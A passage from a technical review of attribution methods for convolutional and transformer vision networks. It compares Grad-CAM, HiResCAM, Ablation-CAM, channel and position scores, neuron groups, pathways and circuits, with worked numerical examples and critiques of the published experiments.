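Draelos and Carin measured how much the maps differ. They modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 so that each ended in one fully connected layer without averaging, and trained them on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of objects. The distance between the map and the locations the network used was always zero for HiResCAM, while for Grad-CAM it ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both in the ResNet.

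The zeros follow from the setup and aren't an experimental result, because HiResCAM is exact for these networks and its map was used to define the locations used. The experiment shows that Grad-CAM's maps differ from the exact ones, but the distances have no natural scale, so it is hard to tell how serious the differences are. The experiment also doesn't cover networks where HiResCAM is not exact.

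Draelos and Carin also measured how much the maps overlapped with the outlines of the objects, dividing the area the two share by the area they cover together. Grad-CAM did slightly better, with 31.8% against 29.1% in the ResNet and 29.4% against 28.9% in the DenseNet.

They argue convincingly that overlap is the wrong test for an explanation. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water and will overlap poorly with the boat. The same objection applies to one of the original tests of Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around the highlighted regions in ImageNet photographs and found that Grad-CAM located objects better than pixel gradients did, with an error rate of 56.5% compared with 61.1%.

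A survey of 42 online workers suggests why Grad-CAM does well on overlap. The workers compared 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from the ResNet, with five workers answering each question. In 16 of the 20 classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger. For dogs, 71% of answers chose Grad-CAM as bigger and 14% chose HiResCAM, while for potted plants the figures were 22% and 68%. In 18 classes, they more often judged Grad-CAM to be focused on the object. So people tended to prefer the map that was less accurate about the network, which is a good reason not to judge attributions by how sensible they look.

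The difference can matter in medicine. Draelos and Carin show examples from a network that finds abnormalities in chest CT scans. For lung conditions, HiResCAM highlights the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlights the heart and the body wall. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) attributes such errors to the averaging step. A doctor who saw the Grad-CAM map might wrongly conclude that the network was relying on the wrong organ. A few chosen examples can't show how often Grad-CAM makes these errors.

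### Ablation-CAM

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, replace the gradient with a removal. They set one channel at a time to zero and use the drop in the score as its weight. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, give the formula as

$$\alpha_k = \frac{S - S_{\setminus k}}{S}$$

where S_{∖k} is the score without channel k. The heatmap then combines the weighted activations as in Grad-CAM.

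Ablation-CAM's weight is a real channel attribution because it is the ablation effect divided by the score. Suppose the score in the two-position example is linear and equals 10. Removing the channel lowers it to 9, so Ablation-CAM gives a weight of 0.1 to the channel that Grad-CAM missed. But the map gives the two positions 0.2 and 0.1, in proportion to their activations, so the position that lowered the score appears as evidence for the class.

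The map also counts a channel's activation twice, because the drop in score already depends on it. Suppose another channel in the last block of ResNet-50 has the same weight for "labrador" as the floppy-ear channel but an average activation of 2.0 instead of 1.0. It contributes twice as much to the score, so its Ablation-CAM weight is twice as large. Its activations are also twice as large, so its total in the map is four times as large. The Ablation-CAM weights alone are better for ranking channels.

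Desai and Ramaswamy report that Ablation-CAM did better than Grad-CAM in objective and subjective evaluations. Like other removal methods, Ablation-CAM needs a forward pass for every channel.

### Channel sums throughout ResNet-50

Melander and colleagues used channel sums to study how ResNet-50 makes its predictions. Their method, CODEC (short for contribution decomposition), computes a score for every hidden neuron, adds up the scores in each channel, and finds groups of channels that tend to contribute together. They computed the neuron scores using integrated gradients along a straight line in pixel space, which gives the same totals as conductance.

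They justify the sums by completeness and describe a channel's total as its net effect on the prediction. Strictly, the total is the channel's share of the prediction's change from the baseline, which can differ from the effect of removing the channel. The sum has a more natural meaning in their second application, models of the retina with eight channels in each of the first two layers. Each channel in these models represents a cell type, so its total is that cell type's contribution across the whole retina.

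To measure how concentrated the channel scores are, they use the Hoyer index. For n channel scores c, its standard form is

$$\frac{\sqrt n - \lVert c\rVert_1 / \lVert c\rVert_2}{\sqrt n - 1}$$

where the numerator contains the sum of the absolute scores divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. The index is 0 if all channels have scores of the same size and 1 if only one channel has a score. For example, four channels with scores 3, 1, 0 and 0 have an index of 0.74.

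This index is the basis for the earlier finding that contributions are concentrated in fewer channels than activations. The index for contributions also rose with depth. Melander and colleagues conclude that only a small subset of channels matters for each decision. However, some of the gap between contributions and activations could come from the signed sum. A channel with large positive and negative scores can end up near zero, while activations after a ReLU can't cancel. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because in the neuron-level maps, before any summing, contributions were also concentrated at fewer positions than activations.

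### Positive and negative parts

Melander and colleagues then split each neuron's contribution into a positive and a negative part and added up each part over the channel. In early layers the sizes of the two sums were highly correlated, so a channel with a large positive sum usually had a large negative one as well. The correlation weakened with depth. Early channels therefore tend to help at some positions and hurt at others, while later channels act more in one direction.

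This is direct evidence that adding up signed scores hides much of what neurons contribute in the early layers of a vision network, although the paper doesn't report what share cancels. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels detect features such as edges, which are similar at neighbouring positions, and that they make both positive and negative contributions to remove this repetition. They compare this to cells in the retina that respond to the difference between a spot and its surroundings.

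A simpler possibility is that the positive and negative sums are correlated in size without any mechanism that balances them. Even if the signs were random, a very active channel would have large sums of both signs, and a quiet channel would have small ones. The end of the trend also follows partly from ResNet-50's architecture, because all 49 neurons of a channel in the last block share a gradient. On any one image, their contributions can differ in sign only if some neurons are more active than at the baseline and others less.

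The order of splitting and summing matters here, and the paper is inconsistent about it. The main text separates the signs before summing, but a formula in the supplement first adds up the whole channel and then assigns the total to the positive or the negative part:

$$C_k^+ = \max(C_k, 0), \qquad C_k^- = \min(C_k, 0)$$

| Neuron scores | Split before summing | Split after summing |
|---|---|---|
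| +5, −5 | 5, −5 | 0, 0 |
| +6, −3 | 6, −3 | 3, 0 |
| +5, −6 | 5, −6 | 0, −1 |

Splitting the scores into positive and negative parts after summing them always leaves one part at zero, so the split gives no information beyond the signed sum. It also cannot show that a channel has both kinds of effect on the same image. The finding about early layers therefore makes sense only if the signs were separated first, as the main text describes. The inconsistency matters more for the next step of CODEC, which uses only the positive parts. A channel with neuron scores of +5 and −6 would enter that step as 5 if the signs were separated first, and as 0 if the scores were summed first.

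### Learned modes

The next step looks for "modes", patterns of channels that contribute together on many images. A mode for labradors might combine channels for floppy ears, short fur and wet noses. Melander and colleagues find the modes with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the channel contributions c of each image as

$$\hat c = D z$$

Each column of D is one mode, a list of non-negative weights for the channels. The vector z contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each mode is present in the image. The autoencoder sets loadings below a threshold to zero, so only some modes are active at once. Training minimises the squared difference between c and its approximation.

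The standard setup had three times as many modes as channels, or 6,144 for the last block. The approximation explained 85% of the variance in contributions, averaged across layers. A separate autoencoder for activations did about as well, at 84%.

To find out what the modes represent, Melander and colleagues correlated each mode's loadings over the 50,000 validation images with whether each image belonged to a given class. Modes from contributions correlated more strongly with classes than modes from activations did, especially in the middle of the network. They also correlated more strongly with classes than individual channels did, even though the autoencoder was trained without class labels.

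However, the contributions contain strong evidence about the label, because Melander and colleagues calculated them for each image's highest class score. For an image classified as "panda", the contributions depend on the gradient of the panda score. Activations contain no such information about the output. Since ResNet-50's predictions are mostly right, contributions would probably have an advantage in this comparison even if both autoencoders found equally meaningful patterns.

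Tracing a mode's most important channels back to the pixels, much as Concept Relevance Propagation does, can show what the mode responds to. Two modes in a middle layer were strongly related to "violin". The maps for such modes highlighted recognisable features like shiny wood and hands, including in photographs of other classes. This is consistent with a mode being a reusable part that several classes share.

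### Removing the channels in a mode

The removal tests are better evidence that the modes matter, because they change the network. For each class, Melander and colleagues took the mode most correlated with it and ranked the channels by their weights in that mode. In one test they removed the top channels, and in the other they kept only those channels. They compared accuracy on the target class with accuracy on another class chosen at random.

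Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most correlated with "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When the network kept only the selected channels, it could still recognise black widows but not the other classes. Across the sampled classes, eliminating a class took fewer channels with contribution modes than with activation modes. The tests became much more selective between the sixth and seventh blocks, which may mean that ResNet-50 begins to organise information by class around that point.

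The approach also worked for the broader category "dog", which covers every breed. Melander and colleagues combined all the modes whose correlation with this category was above 0.2. Removing the leading channels in late blocks eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs, with little effect on other images. Keeping only those channels preserved that ability and reduced accuracy on everything else to nearly zero.

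These results agree with Bau and colleagues' earlier finding that a class can depend on about 4% of a layer's channels. The newer results are a little less secure because Melander and colleagues chose the modes and tested the removals on the same validation images, which Bau and colleagues avoided. Melander and colleagues also compared the modes mainly with activation modes, a fairly weak baseline because activation strength is a poor predictor of the effect of removal. A more demanding test would compare the modes with a simple ranking of channels by their average contribution to the class, which needs no autoencoder.

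Melander and colleagues removed only whole channels in ResNet-50, so these removals don't test the neuron scores inside the sums. They also didn't compare modes learned from signed sums with modes learned from separate positive sums, which would show how much the cancellation in early layers matters for choosing channels.

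## Scores for image positions, neuron groups and pathways

Summing neuron scores over a channel shows which detector mattered, and summing them over the channels at one position shows where in the image detectors mattered, but each sum loses the information the other keeps. Researchers have also scored units that are neither single channels nor single positions, such as groups of neurons that fire together or chains of linked channels.

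### Position scores

The score of a position is the sum of the scores of all its neurons:

$$P[x,y] = \sum_k C[x,y,k]$$

Each value in HiResCAM's heatmap is the sum of the neuron attributions at one position, taken over all channels. These position scores keep completeness, as channel scores do, because each neuron belongs to exactly one position and one channel.

The table shows a small invented layer for a photograph of a labrador next to a cat. The gradient of the labrador score is 0.5 for the floppy-ear channel, 0.2 for the fur channel and −0.4 for the whisker channel. Each cell gives the activation, then the activation times the gradient.

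| Position | Floppy ear | Fur | Whiskers | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's near ear | 4 → 2.0 | 2 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.4 |
| Dog's far ear | 2 → 1.0 | 1 → 0.2 | 0 → 0 | 1.2 |
| Cat's face | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0.2 | 3 → −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Where the heads touch | 2 → 1.0 | 2 → 0.4 | 3 → −1.2 | 0.2 |
| **Channel score** | **4.0** | **1.2** | **−2.4** | **2.8** |

The place where the heads touch gets only 0.2 because the evidence against a labrador there nearly cancels the strong evidence for one. A patch of carpet with one weakly active neuron could get the same score.

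*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calculates position scores for all 1,000 classes. It compresses the 1,000 numbers at each position into a colour, so a single map can show that one region supports dog classes and another supports cat classes. It also scores the positions in one hidden layer by their effect on positions in another. Neither kind of score separates the effects of the different detectors at a position.

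### Why both sums lose part of the story

According to the article, knowing that a floppy-ear detector helped to classify a labrador is interesting, but also knowing where it fired is much more interesting. Channel scores and position scores together don't determine how much each channel contributed at each position. Suppose that a layer has two positions, an ear and a back, and two channels, for ears and fur. In one photograph, the ear channel contributes 3 at the ear and the fur channel contributes 3 on the back. In another, the ear channel contributes 3 on the back, where it responds to a fold of skin, and the fur channel contributes 3 at the ear. All the position scores and channel scores are 3 in both photographs. The last block of ResNet-50 has 49 position scores and 2,048 channel scores, far too few to determine its 100,352 neuron scores.

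The article rejects single neuron scores because there are too many for a person to read. This objection doesn't concern their accuracy, and a program that uses the scores to predict the effects of removal can process all 100,352 of them.

The article's interface partly makes up for the loss by showing a map of a channel's activations when the reader points at that channel. But the map shows where the channel fired, which may not be where it helped, as with the fine-line channel that fired on both the fur and the fence.

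### Correcting the gradients of max pooling

Position scores are more sensitive than channel scores to noise in the gradients. GoogLeNet shrinks its grids with max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small window. On the backward pass, the neuron with that activation gets the whole gradient and the others get zero. If two neighbouring neurons in the same window have the highest activations, 3.0 and 2.9, the first gets the whole gradient, but a tiny change to the photograph could shift it to the second. The windows also overlap, so some positions belong to more windows than others, which can produce a checkerboard pattern in the scores.

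*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes two corrections. It divides each window's gradient among the neurons in proportion to their activations, and it cancels the checkerboard pattern. A PyTorch version of the first correction, in the forum question *How can I more efficiently reduce noise in the gradient*, replaces the maximum with a smooth formula, the sum of the squared activations divided by the sum of their absolute values, and uses its gradient. The table compares the results for a window with activations 3 and 1 and an incoming gradient of 1, omitting a small constant that the code includes.

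| | Gradients | Activation × gradient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary max pooling | 1, 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |
| Shared in proportion to activation | 0.75, 0.25 | 2.25, 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Smooth formula | 0.875, −0.125 | 2.625, −0.125 | 2.5 |

The smooth formula therefore doesn't divide the gradient exactly in proportion, and it can give a weakly active neuron the wrong sign. Both versions also lower the total from 3 to 2.5. The corrected map looks cleaner, but it no longer shows the actual network's gradients.

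The article uses the corrections only for positions. Channels need them less, because a channel's total hardly changes when credit moves between two neighbouring neurons with nearly equal activations. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) identifies a source of noise besides max pooling. It traces checkerboard noise in hidden-layer gradients to convolutions that shrink the grid. ResNet-50 also uses such convolutions.

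### Neuron groups

To keep both the detector and the location without showing every neuron, the article looks for groups of neurons that are active together. It flattens the block into a matrix A, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, then approximates A as a product of two smaller matrices:

$$A \approx PQ, \qquad P \ge 0,\; Q \ge 0$$

Each column of P gives how strongly one group is present at each position, and the matching row of Q gives that group's mixture of channels. This method, non-negative matrix factorisation, usually chooses P and Q to minimise the squared error. Negative entries aren't needed to describe activations after a ReLU, and the article reports that groups found without them seem more independent and meaningful.

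The activations in the labrador-and-cat example are simple enough to factor by hand. The first row is twice the second, and the last row is the sum of the second and third. The second and third rows are therefore enough to build the whole matrix:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0\\2&1&0\\0&1&3\\2&2&3\end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}
$$

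One group combines floppy ears with fur and covers the dog, while the other combines fur with whiskers and covers the cat. Both groups are present where the heads touch, and the fur activation of 2 at that position splits into 1 for each group.

To score a group, one multiplies its share of every activation by the gradient and adds up the results. The dog group has a total of 8 in the floppy-ear channel and 4 in the fur channel, so its labrador score is 8 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 4.8. The cat group scores 2 × 0.2 − 6 × 0.4 = −2.0. The two scores add up to 2.8, the same total as before. At the position that scored only 0.2, the dog group contributes 1.2 and the cat group −1.0.

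Real activations don't factor exactly, and the part the groups miss gets no score. The article's code, which uses the library Lucid, applies the method to a photograph of a dog and a cat. The layer has 14 × 14 positions and 528 channels. The code reduces the channels to six groups and numbers the groups from left to right by where each is strongest.

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
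| Labrador score | 3.75 | 3.76 | −1.20 | 0.71 | −0.53 | −2.12 |
| Tiger cat score | −0.51 | −0.31 | −1.98 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.77 |

The two groups on the left raise the labrador score, and the two on the right raise the tiger cat score while lowering the labrador score. These groups are much easier to read than 103,488 neuron scores. But the article describes the interface they belong to as speculative, and it doesn't report removing a group to see whether the score changes by the predicted amount.

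The groups fit only one image because P records where things are in that photograph. P would be wrong for a photograph with the dog on the other side, and the article recommends calculating new groups for each image. CODEC's modes can be reused across images, but they contain no positions because they are built from channel sums.

### Factoring activations or attributions

The groups also depend on which matrix is factored. Factoring the activations shows what the network detected, factoring the gradients shows what would change its output, and factoring the attributions shows what produced its current output. If the dog is standing on grass, the grass may activate many neurons but have almost no effect on the labrador score. It would then probably get its own group when the activations are factored, but hardly appear when the attributions are factored.

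The article factors activations in its main example. One advantage is that the same groups work for every class, as in the table with labrador and tiger cat scores. Groups from attributions would differ between the two classes. Attributions can also be negative, like the −1.2 for whiskers, and a product of non-negative matrices can't reproduce a negative number. To factor attributions, one would have to factor the positive and negative parts separately or drop the non-negativity constraint.

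Attributions can also inform the factorisation without being factored directly. To make the groups in one layer compatible with those in a later layer, the article splits each activation among the later groups in proportion to the size of its attribution to each. An activation of 4 with attributions of 3 and −1 to two later groups becomes two entries, 3 and 1. The factorisation then tends to separate places, such as fur and a fence, where the same channel has different effects. The article leaves open whether this is the best way to link layers.

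### Switching channels on and off

A pathway is a small part of the network, running from the input to the output, that is supposed to account for one prediction. Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, look for pathways made of whole channels. They multiply each channel by a gate λ, a number that is the same at all its positions, and adjust the gates for one image to minimise

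$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, f(x;\lambda)\big) + \gamma \sum_k |\lambda_k|, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

The first term is small if the gated network gives nearly the same probabilities as the original. The second pushes gates towards zero, which switches channels off. All gates start at 1, and after 30 steps the method keeps the best set that leaves the predicted label unchanged.

On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, VGG-16 needed only 13.5% of its channels on average to keep the same label. Deleting channels in order of activation strength, and stopping before the label changed, left 89%. When Wang and colleagues switched off the 1% of each pathway with the largest gates in the full network, about 0.13% of all channels, accuracy fell by 34 percentage points. The selected channels matter, but the gated network isn't simply the original with channels removed, because a gate can exceed 1 and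 amplify a channel.

*Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) used activations and gradients to choose filters for a whole class instead of a single image. Its single-class networks, which had 90% fewer filters in the higher layers, recognized 98.6% of the images in their class but wrongly assigned 11% of other images to it.

### Critical pathways

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, argue that keeping the same output is the wrong goal. A small example shows why. Suppose that neuron a has an activation of 3 and also suppresses a later neuron h:

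$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a), \qquad S = a + 3h$$

On the photograph, h is 0 and the score is 3, all of it from a. Removing a raises h to 1, and the score stays at 3. A pathway containing only h therefore reproduces the output perfectly, even though h contributed nothing to the original prediction.

To show that this can happen in a real network, Khakzar and colleagues built a pruning method designed to go wrong. It repeatedly removes the active neuron with the smallest product of activation and gradient, but never removes an inactive one. On 1,000 ImageNet images, when 10% of VGG-16's neurons were left, about 69% of those had been inactive in the original network. For learned gates that started at 1, as in Wang and colleagues' method, the figure was only about 8%.

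So the objective allows bad pathways, but a sensible starting point mostly avoids them. The 8% figure may not apply to the original method, because the equations in the comparison use one gate per neuron instead of one per channel.

Khakzar and colleagues instead select the neurons that contribute most to the score. They measure contribution with either the absolute value of activation times gradient or integrated gradients, computed in 50 steps along a straight line from zero to the actual activations. Both methods give inactive neurons a contribution of zero, so these neurons can't enter the pathway.

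They justify this with a proof that a neuron with zero activation has a Shapley value of zero against a zero baseline. Adding it to any set of other neurons leaves the next layer's input unchanged, so every marginal contribution is zero.

The proof assumes that the group consists of the neurons in one layer. If the group spans several layers, as in Neuron Shapley, the result can fail. In the small example, adding h raises the score from 0 to 3 if a is missing and doesn't change it if a is present, so h has a Shapley value of 1.5. The result also depends on the baseline, since a silent neuron can have a nonzero Shapley value against a mean baseline.

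Another weakness is that the method ranks neurons from all layers in one list. Khakzar and colleagues argue that completeness makes the integrated gradients comparable, because the scores in each layer add up to the change in the output from setting that layer to zero. But a neuron in a smaller layer then tends to get a larger share of the total. VGG-16's first convolutional layer has 32 times as many neurons as its last, so the ranking probably favours late layers.

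The tests of the pathways are mostly indirect. In one, Khakzar and colleagues kept 2% of the neurons as the pathway and generated an image that excited it. For a photograph of figs, the image showed figs when they chose the neurons by contribution, but resembled noise for most of the pruning methods. The exception was again pruning with gates that started at 1.

They also turned the pathways into pixel heatmaps by freezing all other neurons at their original values and taking the gradient through the pathway alone. To test a heatmap, they deleted the pixels it ranked highest, retrained the network and checked how far accuracy fell. The pathway heatmaps did much better than integrated gradients on pixels and about as well as Grad-CAM. This is good evidence that hidden neurons can help find important pixels. It is weaker evidence that the chosen neurons are the right ones, since none of these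 tests removes the pathway and measures the drop in the score.

### Circuits of channels

A pathway is a list of units, but a circuit also shows how they are linked, for example that a car detector depends on detectors for wheels and windows. In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) build circuits from channels, which they call neurons. They score a link by multiplying the size of a channel's activation by the gradient of a channel in the next layer, then averaging over example images. This is activation times gradient with a hidden channel as the target instead of a class score. They then choose a fixed number of channels per layer with the strongest links to one another, sweeping back and forth through the layers until the choice stops changing.

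Given 100 photographs of cars, the method found all four channels of a car circuit in GoogLeNet that other researchers had identified by hand, along with several more car detectors. For a harder test, Rajaram and colleagues trained the network on composite images, such as a tabby cat next to pyjamas, with a separate label for each combination. They zeroed a circuit's channels in one layer and restored every channel outside the circuit in the next layer to its original value, so the intervention blocked only the links within the circuit.

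Blocking circuits chosen at random or by the size of the weights had a negligible effect. Blocking circuits of the most active channels did noticeable damage, and blocking circuits chosen by attribution did much more. With the sports-car circuit blocked, the network was about equally likely to choose any label that included the other object in the picture, which suggests that the circuit carries the concept of a sports car rather than one particular label.

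Rajaram and colleagues also removed a circuit for written text from CLIP by cutting only 6% of the links in one layer. CLIP's accuracy at identifying the colour of traffic lights rose from 3% to 87% on images with the name of the wrong colour written over the light. A model that ignored the text and guessed between red and green would get 50%. They tried several layers and circuit sizes, so their best result may be slightly inflated.

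### Granular Concept Circuits

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, also use channels in convolutional networks, but find many circuits for one photograph. Each circuit starts from a channel whose activation is in the top 1% compared with other images. To score a link, they set the channel to zero and measure how much the activation of each channel in the next layer falls. They ignore increases, so a circuit can't include inhibitory links.

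To keep a link, the two channels must also respond to similar content, measured by how many of their most activating images they share. If 4 of the first channel's top 10 images are also among the second's, the overlap is 0.4, and the link is kept if this is above the layer's average. This makes circuits easier to interpret, but it could exclude real links. For example, a wheel detector may be important to a car detector even if the images that activate it most show bicycles.

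Kwon and colleagues removed all the channels in the circuits for each of 100 photographs and recorded the average class score. They compared this with the average score after removing the same number of channels at random or from outside the circuits.

| Network | Intact | Circuits removed | Random channels removed | Channels outside removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
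| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly matter, but the controls are weak. Every circuit starts from a very active channel, whereas many random channels are barely active, so setting them to zero changes little. Equally active channels from outside the circuits would make a fairer comparison. In a separate test on the last block of ResNet-50, Kwon and colleagues removed links in order of strength. The curves were slightly steeper for the gradient-based links from Rajaram and colleagues' method, so measuring each link by removing it didn't produce a better ranking there.

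### Circuits of connections

These circuits link channels, but removing a channel removes all its connections. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) select individual connections between the attention heads and feed-forward modules of vision transformers. They replace what one component sends to another with what it sends when the object has been painted out of the photograph. If this barely changes the class score, they drop the connection. In one transformer, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the target class. The best gradient-based method needed about ten times as many.

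That figure is easier to reach than it seems, because the other 90% of the connections still carry information about the background. The circuits also vary between runs. Two runs on different images of the same class shared only 60% to 80% of the connections found in either, which Żukowska and colleagues attribute to redundancy in the network. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this instability by repeating the search on randomly altered sets of images. It guarantees that its decisions about which parts belong in the circuit would stay the same after a limited number of changes to the image set.

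The choice of unit can matter as much as the choice of links. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) built circuits from neurons and from sparse-autoencoder features, and measured how much of the class score each preserved, averaged over circuit sizes. In a standard vision transformer, neurons preserved 61.4% and features 94.1%. Without correction for noisy gradients, the figures were 26.3% and 74.2%. Correcting the gradients therefore raised the neuron figure by 35.1 points, slightly more than the 32.7 points gained by then switching to features. When neuron circuits perform poorly, inaccurate attribution scores may be part of the reason.

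## Whether neuron scores or channel scores are more faithful

Neither neuron scores nor channel scores are more faithful for every purpose. Neuron scores can predict the effect of removing part of a channel, which a single channel score can't. But if the channel's neurons can compensate for each other, the sum of their scores can be a very poor estimate of the effect of removing the whole channel. Very few studies compare the two directly, so the case for either rests mostly on arguments, small examples and experiments designed for other purposes.

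### The argument for channels

The usual argument for scoring whole channels is that all the neurons in a channel should share one score because they detect the same thing. They apply the same filter, so each computes the same function of the image patch below it.

The first step has an exception at the borders. A filter at the edge of the grid reaches past the image, where most networks fill in zeros. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) reports that convolutional networks learn to use this zero padding as a clue to position. Each layer carries the clue further inwards. In the last block of ResNet-50, the patch below a neuron is wider than the photograph, so it always includes some padding.

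In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed a small photograph in one cell of a black grid and trained a version of ResNet-18 to name the cell. The network was right every time, even on a 7 × 7 grid, although it ended by averaging each channel over all positions, which should remove the location. It could do this because each of its final channels had learned to respond to a photograph in one particular cell.

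That network had to learn positions, but Islam and colleagues also found position-dependent channels in DeepLabv3, a network built from a ResNet-50 that labels every pixel of a street scene. They ranked its 2,048 final channels by how much each channel's average changed when they mirrored the image. Setting the top 500 to zero lowered the overlap with the correct labels from 74.0% to 64.7%, while removing 500 random channels lowered it to 70.5%. The random channels may be too weak a control, since very active channels also tend to change more when the image is mirrored. In a second comparison that avoids this problem, removing the ten channels that most preferred pedestrians on the left lowered the overlap in the left half of the image by 0.6 points, against 0.08 for the ten that most preferred the right.

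The second step fails for polysemantic channels, which respond to several unrelated things. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that channel 1660 near the end of a ResNet-50 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflower. They began with channels that contribute to at least two classes. Such a channel might still detect one thing, such as fur on two breeds of dog, so they compared which channels in the previous layer activated it for each class. They counted a channel as polysemantic if the cosine similarity of the two patterns was below 0.5, and channel 1660 only just qualified, at 0.47.

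They then split each polysemantic channel in two by dividing its incoming connections, and added a third channel to correct for connections counted twice. This left the network's output unchanged. On average, the new channels had 114% and 125% of the original activation on images of their own class, and −9% and −21% on images of the other class. This separation is good evidence that the original channels combined two detectors. *PURE* (2024) describes polysemantic channels in ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and separates their uses similarly, by clustering the contributions from lower layers.

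That channel 1660 responds to both clocks and cauliflowers is a weaker objection to channel scores than it looks. Hesse and colleagues expect a network to combine two things in one channel mainly when they rarely occur together. If so, few photographs contain both a clock and a cauliflower, and the channel usually has one meaning per photograph. Averaging its scores over many photographs mixes the two meanings. This problem affects neuron scores just as much, since every neuron in channel 1660 uses the same filter and can respond to both objects.

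A channel sometimes responds to two things in one image. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by treating each position separately. Suppose two neurons in the same channel each get an input of 3, one from an earlier channel for clock hands and the other from an earlier channel for florets. Their activations are equal, but the sources differ. DUNE clusters these input patterns and divides the filter's weights among several subunits, whose activations add up exactly to the original activation. Each subunit covers all positions, like a channel, but only one of the input patterns that make the channel fire.

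The third step doesn't follow even if the first two are true. A neuron's score depends on how later layers use its activation, and this may vary by position even for the same feature. For example, the fine-line channel fires on both the fur and the fence, but only the fur supports "labrador". Detecting the same feature is a good reason to give a channel's neurons one label, but it doesn't show that they have the same effect. The argument works best at the end of ResNet-50, where every position has the same weight, and less well in VGG-16, where the weights can differ.

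### The argument for neurons

The argument for neurons is that later layers receive each neuron's activation separately and can use each one differently. Neuron scores can also be added up to give channel scores, but they can't be recovered from a channel's total. Neuron scores therefore contain more information, so they should be at least as faithful.

The claim about later layers is true except where the network averages over positions. The claim that neuron scores add up to the channel's score is true of gradient methods that define the channel's score as that sum. It is false for removal scores and Shapley values, because a channel can have an effect that none of its neurons has alone.

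Another problem with the conclusion is that more detailed scores aren't necessarily more accurate. A method can get a channel's total score right but assign it to the wrong positions. This error is more likely between neighbouring neurons, because their patches overlap so much that the next layer can often get the same information from either. In the last block of ResNet-50, neighbouring patches are offset by only 32 pixels.

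### Three neurons in two channels

A small example shows how the levels can disagree. Channel A has two neurons, a₁ and a₂, channel B has one neuron, b, and all three activations are 1. The score is

$$S = \max\big(0,\; \max(a_1, a_2) + b - 1\big)$$

The score S requires evidence from both channels, but either neuron in channel A is enough, as if the network had to find fur and at least one floppy ear. With all three neurons active, S is 1. Setting only a₁ or only a₂ to zero doesn't change S. Removing channel A sets both to zero and lowers S from 1 to 0.

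To compute the Shapley values, neurons are added one at a time. Neuron a₁ adds 1 only in the order b, a₁, a₂, which is one of six possible orders, so its value is 1/6. Neuron a₂ also gets 1/6, and b gets the other 2/3. Channel A's neurons therefore total 1/3. If a₁ and a₂ must be added together as a single player, A and B each add 1 in one of the two possible orders, so A gets 1/2.

Conductance also assigns 1/2 to channel A. If all three activations rise steadily from a baseline of zero, the output score stays at 0 until they reach 0.5, then rises to 1. During this second half, channel A and neuron b each have a gradient of 1, so each gets half the credit.

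| Measure | a₁ | a₂ | b | a₁ + a₂ | A as one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Conductance | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Activation × gradient | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two gradient methods split A's credit equally between a₁ and a₂ only under the table's assumption that tied neurons share the gradient. If a₁ were slightly larger throughout, it would get all of A's credit and a₂ would get none, but the channel's score would hardly change.

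None of the neuron scores correctly predicts the effect of every removal. Activation times gradient correctly predicts the effect of removing A, but not of removing a₁ alone. Conductance and the grouped Shapley value predict only half of the actual effect of removing A, because they divide the credit between two channels that are both necessary.

The gap between the two Shapley values for A grows with the size of the channel. Suppose A had 49 neurons, any one of which was enough together with b. Then b would add 1 unless it came first among the 50 neurons, so its Shapley value would be 0.98. A's neurons would share the remaining 0.02, while A as a single player would still get 0.5.

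### Interactions within and between channels

To see where the gap comes from, one can write the example as a sum of interactions, where u is again 1 if all the units in its subscript are present and 0 otherwise:

$$V = u_{\{a_1,b\}} + u_{\{a_2,b\}} - u_{\{a_1,a_2,b\}}$$

The Shapley value divides each term equally among its members. Channel A gets half of each of the first two terms whether its two neurons are separate players or the channel is one player. Its share of the last term, which is subtracted, is 2/3 with separate neurons and 1/2 as one player. A's total is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3 with separate neurons and 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2 as one player.

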